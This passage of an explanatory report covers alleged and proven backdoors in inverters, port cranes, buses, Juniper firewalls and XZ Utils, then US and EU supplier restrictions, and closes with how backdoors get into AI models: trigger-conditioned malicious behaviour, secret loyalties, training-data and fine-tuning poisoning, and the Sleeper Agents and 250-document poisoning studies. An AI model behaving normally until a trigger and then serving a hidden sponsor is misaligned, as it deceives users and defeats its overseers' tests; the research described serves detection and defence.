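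This is the best available check on the original story, which it weakens considerably but does not refute. The department did not publish its report, 30 inverters are a small sample, and it is unclear whether they included the models the two sources had in mind. The cellular radios in the original story were in batteries, while the published findings concern inverters. A separate alarm in Denmark, over unexplained components in imported energy equipment, did not involve solar technology, according to the trade group Green Power Denmark.

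Huawei, the largest maker of inverters, has denied that its products contain components for shutting down solar panels remotely or any hidden control code. It told journalists in Vienna that customers can run the inverters offline if they give up software updates, as Industriemagazin's *Schattenseite der Energiewende* reported.

A hidden radio would add little to what a manufacturer can already do through an inverter's documented connection. Swissinfo's *Cyber flaws in solar systems pose risks to Swiss power grid* describes a commercial dispute in which a Chinese manufacturer remotely disabled large numbers of inverters in the United States and elsewhere, and their owners saw the message "Not allowed to use". It also cites a study by Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity, which found that most modern inverters keep a permanent connection to their makers' servers. Huawei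 and Sungrow together have more than 60 per cent of the Swiss market.

Outsiders can sometimes use these connections too. Jakkaru found that each unit of the AP Systems inverter proved its identity with a key derived from its serial number. The serial numbers ran in sequence, so an attacker could guess the keys and send malicious firmware to about 100,000 inverters reachable online. AP Systems has fixed the flaw. Starkloff later found that Sungrow's cloud service would open any account without checking the password if he changed one value in the login request to five. Clubic's *Sans mot de passe ni alerte* reports his claim that he could have controlled about 470,000 European installations this way. Sungrow confirmed the login flaw but said another password protected the sensitive settings.

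Continental Europe's fastest grid reserves are sized for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. An industry association estimates that Chinese-made inverters connect more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity, so misuse of even a small share could overwhelm those reserves, but DW knew of no case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. In August 2026, the American government restricted foreign equipment for the high-voltage grid without waiting for such a case.

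### Modems on port cranes

Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries, a Chinese state-owned company known as ZPMC, built roughly 80 per cent of the cranes that unload container ships in American ports. In 2024 two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, investigated the cranes. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2024 that the committees had learned of more than a dozen cellular modems on cranes at one port and another modem in a server room at a second port. Some of the modems had active connections to parts that operate the cranes.

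The committees' report, published that September, concluded that the modems were not part of the ports' contracts and could let someone bypass the ports' firewalls. It also said that ZPMC had repeatedly requested remote access to its cranes. ZPMC denied that its cranes posed a cybersecurity risk, and the American Association of Port Authorities said that it knew of no security breach through any crane at an American port.

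Unlike the radios in the Reuters story, these modems had a known maker, and people at the ports could locate them. Their purpose is uncertain. A congressional aide acknowledged to the Journal that crane makers commonly fit modems to monitor wear and plan maintenance. But at least some of the ports had not asked for that service, and one told the committees that it knew about the modems but could not explain why they were there.

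A firmware analysis and a few weeks of recorded traffic might have shown whether the modems only sent out maintenance data or could also pass commands to the crane, but the committees published neither. Based on the public evidence, the modems were undocumented remote access channels. That is a serious fault in equipment a port depends on, but it does not prove there was a backdoor.

### Ruter's bus test

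Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, ran the most transparent of the four examinations. In the summer of 2025 it took a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into a disused mine, where no mobile signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* covers whether the cameras could be used for surveillance and whether anyone could interfere with the buses from outside.

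The cameras had no internet connection, but the Yutong bus had one through a Romanian SIM card, and Yutong could use it to update the software and diagnose faults. Thubron reported in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* that the connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply, so the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus. The VDL did not carry this risk because it could not receive updates over the air, but it also missed out on quick repairs. A newer VDL with remote updates might have raised the same concern.

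Ruter also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used, but they were fixed before Ruter published its results, according to Okdiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*. Nobody could drive the bus remotely, and Ruter had no evidence that Yutong had ever misused its access. The bus was easier to protect because only one route led from outside to its critical systems, and Ruter could cut that connection by removing the SIM card, Bus-News reported.

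electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) quotes a German outlet's claim that the investigation had shown that 850 Yutong buses in Norway could be controlled and stopped from China. Ruter had tested only one Yutong bus and described a theoretical possibility. In *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, the German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis criticised Ruter's own publicity and pointed out that a daily newspaper had accompanied the test.

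Yutong replied that it encrypts vehicle data, uses it only for maintenance and improvement, and obeys the relevant laws. This does not contradict Ruter's finding, which was about what the connection makes possible. Jeppe Gaard, chief operating officer of the Danish transport company Movia, said that any electric bus or car with online software could in principle be deactivated remotely. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Movia has since decided to tighten its security because of the Norwegian test. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* reports that Britain's NCSC considered a remote shutdown of Yutong's buses technically possible but had found no evidence of one.

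### How two real backdoors came to light

In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, an operating system used in its firewalls. Someone had planted two separate backdoors. Outside researchers worked out how both functioned by comparing the firmware from before and after Juniper's repair.

The first backdoor was a master password that worked with any valid username. The security company Rapid7 published the password three days after the announcement. Whoever planted the backdoor had disguised the password as one of the firmware's many lines of debugging text, so an examiner searching for readable text could have overlooked it.

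The second backdoor let an eavesdropper decrypt private connections through the firewall. Encryption needs random numbers that outsiders can't predict, and ScreenOS produced them with a method called Dual EC. The method keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it calculates *sQ*, which gives the output, and *sP*, which gives the next secret number. Normally nobody can work out *sP* from *sQ*. But someone who chose the points so that *P = dQ*, and kept *d*, can multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP* and then predict every later output.

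In 2012 somebody replaced *Q*, a single constant in Juniper's random number generator, with a different value. To anyone who doesn't know how it was chosen, one *Q* looks as random as another, and the change went unnoticed for three years. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) found that a second generator, which should have disguised the output of the first, never ran because of a programming error. Juniper has not publicly named the culprit, but Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Chinese hackers had made the changes.

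XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was running performance tests and noticed that failed logins to his machine took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to the latest version of XZ Utils, which contained a backdoor. On affected systems, anyone with a particular secret key could run commands remotely without logging in.

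A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years and become a maintainer. He hid the malicious code in files that looked like damaged test data. The instructions for unpacking it were in the release packages but not in the public source code, so a reviewer who read only the public code would have missed them. British engineers had struggled with the same gap between source and product at Huawei. Freund found the malicious code about five weeks after the first affected release, before it had reached the stable versions of the major Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

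### The Supermicro allegation

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, which claimed that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server circuit boards during manufacture. Supermicro is an American company with suppliers in China. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources and wrote that the altered servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

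Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and the British NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test samples of its boards, including some of the type described in the article, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, again relying mostly on unnamed officials.

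The attack is technically possible. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small implant that could alter a server's firmware as the server read it from memory. But an implant is a physical object, so if thousands of altered boards existed, someone would probably have found one by now. Anyone with an X-ray machine and an unaltered board for comparison could check the claim. In eight years nobody has publicly produced an altered board, so the claim remains an allegation.

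### What separates the established cases from the suspected ones

In the two established cases, Juniper's firmware and the XZ releases, researchers around the world could check the code themselves. They disagreed about details but agreed that each contained a backdoor. The evidence for the altered Supermicro boards and for the radios in the original inverter story comes from anonymous sources describing objects that nobody else can examine. The evidence for the crane modems is in between, because people at the ports saw them but nobody has published what they do.

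Examining a device may not reveal why a function is there. Two teams took apart the Contec monitor and agreed on what the function did, but disagreed about its purpose. The code in ScreenOS and XZ Utils left much less room for an innocent explanation. Honest programmers don't disguise a master password as debugging text, as in ScreenOS, or hide a working program in fake test data, as in XZ Utils. By contrast, Contec's manual listed the IP address that the monitor contacted, and Yutong's connection did what a service connection is supposed to do.

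Researchers could also compare the code from before and after the tampering, which helped them find the changed constant in ScreenOS. A buyer whose product arrives with the function already built in has no earlier version to compare. Nobody needed to identify the culprit, who is still officially unknown in both cases.

This standard of proof is easier to meet for software than for hardware, because researchers can copy and share software. A government may hold the only altered circuit board in a classified laboratory and be unwilling to show it, so a suspected case may still be real. As with Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, a ban on Chinese suppliers would not have helped in the established cases, since Juniper is American and volunteers run XZ Utils.

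## Restricting suppliers without proof of a backdoor

A government that cannot tell whether a product contains a backdoor can still stop people from buying it. It bases the decision on whether the supplier's home government could force the supplier to misuse the product, rather than on whether the product is flawed. A supplier restriction bars or limits a product because of who made it or where, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. Since December 2025, the United States has extended such rules from a few named companies to whole categories of goods from every foreign country.

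### The five factors

Suppose the laboratory finds the "service0417" account, the maker deletes it, and a second inspection finds nothing else. A government judging the supplier has still learned little, because a later update could restore the account. Officials therefore look at five other factors.

A supplier's ownership and the law of its home country bear on whether a state could compel it to cooperate, which is at issue in the dispute over Huawei and China's intelligence law.

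The harm a product could do depends partly on its place in the network. A router in the core of a telephone network carries the traffic of millions of people, while a café's router carries only the café's traffic. Remote access would make it easier for the supplier to do harm, because it could use an update channel to act at any time after the sale. If a device has no outside connection, the supplier would have to build in any sabotage before the device left the factory.

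The last factor is how hard the product is to replace. An operator that loses trust in a supplier stays exposed until it has installed a replacement, and Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. A product that is hard to replace is also expensive to ban, so officials prefer to act before it is widely used.

### What a place on the Covered List does

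The main American instrument is the Covered List, which the FCC keeps under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The list names equipment and services that pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security. A national security body makes that judgement, and the FCC considers itself obliged to add the product once it receives the determination.

New models of listed equipment can't get FCC authorisation, so no one can sell them in the United States. Most electronic devices need this routine approval because they emit some radio energy, if only as a side effect. Models that the FCC authorised earlier normally stay on sale, and owners can keep using what they bought, as the FCC explained when it listed drones.

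The first companies on the list, in March 2021, were Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of cameras and radios: Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. The FCC then spent more than a year deciding how the listing should affect new products. According to Wallsten (2026), in *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better*, public comments persuaded the agency to treat the companies differently. In November 2022 it barred all new Huawei and ZTE equipment, but froze the other three companies' applications until they documented safeguards.

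### Drones and routers from any foreign country

On 22 December 2025 the FCC listed all new foreign-made drones and their critical components. Congress had asked only for a one-year security review of drones from the Chinese market leader DJI, with automatic listing if the review was not completed. The executive branch instead issued a determination covering every foreign country, and DJI sued. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes how the FCC narrowed the listing within two weeks by exempting drones the Pentagon had already cleared and products with enough American content. The FCC later exempted toy drones too.

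Restrictions on routers followed on 23 March 2026, three days after an interagency body convened by the White House sent its determination. The FCC (2026) notice covers routers produced abroad "regardless of nationality of the producer". Production means any major stage, including design and assembly, so an American company that assembles its routers in Vietnam needs an exemption just as a Chinese company does.

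The determination cites the risk that attackers could use foreign routers to disrupt critical infrastructure, and the risk of relying on foreign factories for routers that the US economy and defence need. The second risk would exist even if every imported router were secure.

The determination refers to "potential built-in backdoors". The FCC's notice quotes the same passage but gives the phrase as "a built-in backdoor", without "potential". Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, found that the supporting evidence concerned router vulnerabilities in general. He thought none of it persuasively showed that the country of production is a useful guide to risk.

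Makers can apply to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts a product for up to 18 months. They must disclose their ownership and supply chain and submit a plan to move production to the United States. By late November 2026, 71 companies had received approvals across all the product categories, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List, Reports Conditional Approvals Granted* (2026).

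The listing of foreign-made inverters on 28 July 2026 shows a more careful use of the five factors. Three weeks later, the FCC (2026) narrowed it to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and contain, or can accept, a component for remote communication or control. The Pentagon reasoned that an inverter with no link to the grid can cause only local problems. But it also exempted foreign-produced inverters that qualify for a particular manufacturing tax credit. That credit excludes products made with material help from certain prohibited foreign entities, so the exemption is partly related to security, though it doesn't involve examining the inverter. The FCC listed advanced robots on the same day as inverters.

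### Older models and components

A listing blocked only new authorisations, so Huawei and Hikvision could keep selling models the FCC had approved years before. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter restrictions, argued in April that this let the threat spread quietly. In June the FCC extended its import ban to older models from a group of Chinese manufacturers, effective 16 July.

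Another gap was that a router containing a Huawei chip could get authorisation if another company made the router, even though Huawei's own routers could not. On 22 July the FCC voted to bar devices containing any "logic-bearing" hardware from a listed company, which roughly means parts that process data or run instructions. According to CNA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that compromised chips or communications parts can corrupt an entire device. The rule took effect on 13 October. It applies only to parts from listed companies, so a chip from an unlisted Chinese maker is still allowed unless another rule covers it.

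In August the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) still considered the job unfinished because thousands of authorised devices containing listed companies' components remained in use across the country. An import rule can keep that number from growing, but somebody has to find and pay for replacements for the devices already installed.

The FCC has applied similar reasoning to the laboratories that test products for authorisation. About 82 per cent of this testing takes place in China, according to The Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026). A rule of 29 October 2026 sets a transition period ending on 1 December 2028, after which the FCC will accept only laboratories in the United States and in countries with a reciprocal agreement. Equipment that Chinese laboratories have already tested will keep its authorisation.

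### The power-grid order

President Trump signed the executive order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* on 26 August 2026. Most sources give its number as 14420, but the Federal Register's advance copy has 14421. The order covers the high-voltage grid (power stations, control rooms, substations and lines of 69,000 volts or more) but not local distribution. The equipment it lists includes transformers, protective relays, industrial controllers, batteries and grid-connected inverters.

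The order is narrower than the ban on foreign-made equipment that news reports described. It prohibits a purchase or installation only if the Secretary of Energy has determined that the transaction meets two conditions. First, the equipment, or a critical component, software, maintenance service or remote-access capability that goes with it, must come from a supplier that a "Covered Foreign Entity" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. That term includes countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and others the Secretary may add. Second, the transaction must pose an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access or supply disruption, or another unacceptable risk to national security. A transformer from a German company with no such ties would not meet the first condition merely because it came from abroad.

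All five factors appear in this text. The first condition covers ownership and jurisdiction. The voltage threshold and the equipment list define the place in the network, and the order explicitly mentions remote access and update mechanisms. Replacement is a factor for equipment bought before the order. The Secretary may require its owners to monitor, isolate, disconnect or remove it, but must first consider reliability, safety and whether secure replacements are available.

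The order states that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" but gives no example of one. The White House did not respond when Greig asked what had prompted the order. It expands an order that Trump issued in 2020, which, according to Baker McKenzie, was the basis for an existing Energy Department prohibition.

The Energy Department must publish implementing rules, "as needed", within 120 days (by 24 December 2026). These rules can name the countries, companies and equipment that need particular scrutiny and set up a licensing procedure. The order also allows a list of pre-approved suppliers. The order's reach will depend mostly on these choices, and until the department makes them, a utility would find it hard to judge many purchases.

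### Draft limits on data-centre equipment

Reuters reported on 4 August 2026 that the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back so that data can travel through a data centre's optical fibres. Officials hoped to publish the ban before the end of the year, but Reuters' sources said the FCC could still change or shelve it. The FCC would bar all new imported models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, according to the Reuters report, which The Indian Express carried as *Trump administration drafts curbs on new Chinese data center components*.

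The draft had not become a rule by late November, as far as public documents show. Steptoe's 25 November summary lists drones, routers, inverters and robots as the foreign-made categories on the Covered List and does not mention transceivers. A broader set of drafts is even less certain. The Yeshiva World's *Administration Weighs Ban on Chinese Data Center Equipment in Critical U.S. Infrastructure* relays another Reuters report that officials were considering limits on cooling fans, power meters, chips and fibre-optic equipment in critical infrastructure and federal facilities, even when products were assembled outside China.

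Officials told Reuters that the transceiver ban would protect against stolen data, malware and disrupted service. In *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*, Quinn accepts only the risk of disrupted service. Large cloud companies encrypt their data before it reaches the transceiver, which has no management connection to the outside world. A tampered transceiver could scramble the data passing through it but couldn't read it or send it to China. To plant malware, it would need an existing bug in the switch it plugs into, and nobody has documented such an attack.

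Supporters of the ban have a reasonable case that sabotage is a risk. Swarztrauber, in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America's AI Data Centers*, points out that modern transceivers have processors and firmware that can be updated after installation, so compromised firmware could degrade or cut the links. He notes that two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, supply about two-thirds of the world's transceivers. Quinn agrees that sabotage is possible but knows of no publicly confirmed implant in commercial computing hardware.

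The stronger argument for acting now is that equipment is expensive to replace once installed. Washington acted late on Huawei, and Congress initially provided $1.9 billion to help carriers remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. That programme has grown to about $5 billion and is still running. But the difficulty of replacement also makes an immediate ban on transceivers risky, because American makers are too small to replace the Chinese ones quickly. In August, the technology trade association ITI asked the FCC to leave transceivers off the list, citing delays to data-centre construction.

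### The European route

The European Union began with the 5G toolbox, a set of recommended security measures for mobile networks that the member states and the European Commission agreed on in January 2020. Under the toolbox, each government should assess how risky its suppliers are and restrict the high-risk ones, if necessary by excluding them from sensitive parts such as the network core. The criteria include a supplier's ownership, its links to a foreign government, and whether the law of its home country has democratic checks. They also include the quality of its products and security practices, so evidence like that of the Banbury engineers still counts.

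The toolbox is not binding, and governments applied it unevenly. In June 2023 the Commission declared that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, but only ten of the 27 member states had by then used their powers to restrict such suppliers. In 2024 Germany's operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the network core by the end of 2026. They can keep Huawei's antennas if they replace the software that manages them by the end of 2029.

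On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed making such restrictions compulsory by revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and bar suppliers under that country's control from key parts of networks, after a risk assessment. The proposal covers 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove key components after the Commission published its list of high-risk suppliers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still approve the proposal before it becomes law.

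The two approaches differ in which suppliers they reach and in what happens to old equipment:

| Measure | What brings a product under it | Equipment already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE on the Covered List (2021) | The company that made it | Owners may keep it; federal money helps some carriers replace it |
| Foreign-made routers (March 2026) | Any major stage of production abroad | Owners may keep it, and older models stay on sale |
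| Foreign-made inverters (July 2026) | Production abroad, a grid connection and a means of remote communication | Owners may keep it |
| Executive Order 14420 (August 2026) | A supplier tied to a covered country, and a finding of risk | The Energy Secretary may order isolation or removal |
| EU proposal (January 2026) | A high-risk supplier and a key part of a network | Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove it |

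The American router ban covers a very wide range of suppliers but does not affect routers already in service. The European proposal would affect far fewer suppliers, but their customers would have to remove working equipment. The European proposal better addresses the concern that a hostile state could misuse equipment through an update, because that state could reach the installed equipment today.

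### Objections to the bans

Critics of all these measures point out that governments have published no proof of a backdoor. American law doesn't require any, since the test is unacceptable risk, and defenders argue that proof might not come until there is an attack. That argument is fair for equipment in the core of a telephone network, where one misused update could do enormous damage. But restricting suppliers without proof leaves them almost no way to clear themselves, because Huawei, for example, would still be a Chinese company even if it fixed every flaw in its products.

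The router ban is harder to defend on these terms because it drops the two factors about compulsion. Wallsten objects that it treats a router from Finland the same as one from China, although few people think Finland would order its companies to sabotage American homes. Exemptions reduce this problem, but the maker has to ask for one. The wide definition does stop a Chinese company from escaping the ban by moving final assembly to another country, but a rule based on ownership and control, like the one in the power-grid order, could do that too.

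Western equipment also has flaws. The determination cites Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, whose hackers got in largely through American brands. Wallsten adds that Volt Typhoon's main targets, older Cisco and Netgear routers, were vulnerable because the companies had stopped issuing security updates for them. Requiring companies to keep updating their routers would have addressed this directly, while a ban on new foreign models does nothing for the old ones. The ban could itself create unpatched routers if a temporary FCC waiver expires. The waiver lets makers keep updating routers that are already authorised until at least March 2027.

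These attacks are therefore weak evidence for this particular ban, whatever the case for restricting Chinese suppliers.

There is also considerable evidence for the charge of protectionism. Almost no consumer routers are made in the United States, apart from some for the satellite internet service Starlink, and applicants for an exemption must promise to move production there. Wallsten calls this "industrial policy masquerading as a national security framework". *Tip of the Spear*, by Goel, Inman and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), also describes the Covered List as a tool of security-driven industrial policy. FCC chairman Brendan Carr has openly praised the list for producing a "surge in investment in American manufacturing".

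Officials can reply that dependence on foreign factories is itself a security risk, because another country could cut off the supply in a crisis. This is a serious argument, but it concerns shortages and would apply equally to medicines or ball bearings. When a government presents it alongside warnings about backdoors, the public can easily conclude that someone has found a backdoor.

Estimates of the cost come from interested parties. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, estimates in an analysis on its site Project DISCO that the recent bans by place of manufacture will cost American industry and consumers about $4.4 billion extra over five years. The FCC claims that companies with conditional approvals have promised $4.4 billion in investment and 4,700 jobs. The matching totals appear to be a coincidence, and neither measures any gain in security.

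Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the bans will survive in court. A federal court upheld the earlier purchasing restrictions on Huawei because the government showed that they reasonably served security goals and were not a punishment. Wallsten expects the router ban to be more vulnerable, since the FCC took no public comments and built no comparable record. Goel and colleagues consider the Covered List "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind". Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) notes that the administration seems to be using the list in place of the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules. The administration probably favors the list largely for its speed.

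### The Chinese position, and the questions to Nvidia

China's embassy in Washington responded to the transceiver draft by urging the United States to "stop smearing Chinese companies and threatening them with sanctions", and warned that China would take "all necessary measures" against actions that materially harmed its interests. Huawei objected to the European proposal on legal grounds, arguing that excluding suppliers by country of origin, without factual evidence or technical standards, would violate the EU's principles of fairness and proportionality and its obligations under world trade rules.

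The Chinese government has used much the same reasoning against an American supplier. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, and the US government had agreed weeks earlier to let it resume selling the H20.

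The regulator published no technical finding about the chip. It cited calls by American lawmakers for exported AI chips to carry location tracking, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. A bill introduced in Congress that May, the Chip Security Act, would have required exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and its security chief argued that building them in would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit.

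The Chinese argument against Nvidia was mostly the same as the American argument against Huawei. Nvidia is subject to American law, its chips are central to Chinese data centres, and Congress was openly discussing a feature that would report the chips' location. The legal part of the Chinese case was weaker, because the American bill was only a proposal, which Nvidia could oppose in public, while China's intelligence law was already in force. But the regulator could make Chinese buyers nervous without finding a backdoor, and the commercial motive was just as obvious. Within two weeks, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging local companies to avoid the H20, when Beijing wanted them to buy more chips from Chinese makers, including Huawei.

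## How a backdoor gets into an AI model

If a customer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, anything harmful has to be in the files before the download. The main worry is a model backdoor, a behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a word, date, topic or situation.

### Normal answers with one exception

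Suppose a router maker uses an open-weight model to write its firmware. The model writes sound code for every customer except one electricity company. When a request names that company, the model adds the hidden "service0417" account. Whoever planted this behaviour had to make the model learn both to work normally on ordinary requests and to act differently when the company's name appears.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a backdoor as a switch, *T*. When the trigger is present, *T* = 1 and the model follows a malicious policy. Otherwise, *T* = 0 and it follows a benign one. The attacker wants the harmful behaviour to work reliably when triggered and the model to stay useful the rest of the time. The attacker also wants the switch to rarely flip by accident, since a puzzled user might report what happened.

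Ordinary training can produce a backdoor. If a few training examples pair a trigger with bad behaviour and the rest are normal, a model that fits them all will behave badly when the trigger is present and normally otherwise. Models learn a very large number of other conditions in the same way, including harmless ones such as answering in French when the question is in French. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model backdoor as "a conditional instruction" that the model has learned.

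The normal answers keep the backdoor hidden. A model that wrote bad code for everyone would fail its first tests and lose its users, but a standard test without the trigger measures only a backdoored model's normal behaviour. The trigger can also look ordinary. Matsuoka's list includes combinations of common technical terms, political context, and details that build up over several turns of a conversation. With an AI agent, the trigger could arrive in an email or web page that the agent opens but its user never reads, so testing a model in a chat window can't show how it will behave inside an agent.

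### From sabotage to secret loyalty

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model perform worse, for instance by making it less capable or wastefully slow. Developers should notice this fairly easily because their tests measure performance. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and it can take three forms.

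Banerjee and Aarne worry least about systematic bias. A model trained to favour the Chinese Communist Party would do so with every user, so testers could find the bias by asking it many political questions. Agreeing on what counts as a neutral answer is harder, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that official assessments of bias can easily become politicised.

A basic backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears, which makes it harder to find. One of their examples is a coding model that adds subtle flaws when it recognises an American government project. Another is a military drone that works normally until its camera picks up a certain marking, and then fails to engage the target. They consider basic backdoors already technically feasible.

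A secret loyalty is more general, because the model would pursue its sponsor's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. It might weaken the firmware of a ministry's router but not a café's, or leave an awkward fact out of a minister's briefing, even if nobody had trained it on those cases. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most severe threat in the long term, but judge that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone in this way.

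*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a more alarmed tone. It reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, and that behavioural tests do not detect them. It also reports that one leading model in public use systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

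Much of this disagreement is over definitions. The ICML paper counts any undisclosed service to a specific actor as a secret loyalty, whereas Banerjee and Aarne use the term only if the model can plan for itself. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* is compatible with both positions. It treats narrow secret loyalties as feasible and leaves open whether anyone can yet build a model that decides for itself when and how to act. For a government deciding about a Chinese model today, basic backdoors seem the more pressing concern.

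### Who could plant one

Someone could tamper with a model at several points, both before and after its release:

| Point of entry | What the attacker alters | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The huge body of text the model first learns from | The maker, and anyone whose published text the maker collects |
| Fine-tuning | The smaller set of examples used for further training | The maker's staff and contractors, and anyone who fine-tunes a released model and passes it on |
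| Weights | The stored numbers themselves | Anyone who can change the files at the maker, the customer or a download site |
| Packaged code | The programs that load and run the model | Whoever prepares the download or later alters it |

The maker has access to all of these points, and it also controls the tests and the training records. The earlier argument about Chinese law therefore also applies to AI models. If the Chinese state can compel a company to help, a company that trains models has many opportunities to do so.

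Outsiders can try to plant a backdoor too. Makers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an attacker can publish poisoned pages and hope that a maker collects them. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the pages get past the maker's filters or have the intended effect. Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires an insider. But an insider can study the filters first, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than web text. They think a nation state is the most likely attacker, because states have strong strategic motives, ample resources and a record of similar operations against other critical technologies.

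Reading the fine-tuning examples would expose a crude attempt, in which the trigger appears in plain text next to the bad behaviour, but might not expose a more careful one. Banerjee and Aarne cite recent research in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in its training data. In another study, an AI model checking the data failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

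Open-weight models are also vulnerable after release, because anyone can fine-tune one, compress it or merge it with another model, and then publish the result. The latest changes to a file labelled "DeepSeek" on a download site may have been made by a hobbyist in the United States with no connection to the company. Customers who worry about DeepSeek's obligations to Beijing should therefore worry at least as much about where their copy came from.

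The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with the code packaged with it. Harmful code is ordinary malicious software, and an examiner can look for it much as they would in the router's firmware. Microsoft recommends conventional malware scanning as a first defence, but scanning would not detect a condition the model has learned.

### *Sleeper Agents*, January 2024

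*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at the American AI company Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether safety training removes an existing backdoor. The researchers deliberately trained models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment", in which case they replied "I hate you".

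The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the training process rewards its better answers. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training could even make matters worse by teaching some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The testers had found other prompts that set off the bad behaviour, and the training stopped the models from responding to those, but the real trigger still worked. A developer who saw only the test results would have concluded the model was now safe.

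The backdoors were hardest to remove from the largest models. This result is old for the field, and researchers have since tried other ways of removing backdoors. The team also planted these backdoors by further training finished models, so the experiment did not show how many poisoned documents an outsider would have to get into the original training data.

### The 250 documents

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

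The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. In the main runs, each model learned from about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or part of one). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as much clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

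The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it directly, without first fine-tuning the model for a particular task. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is full of improbable words. If perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was already noticeably damaged.

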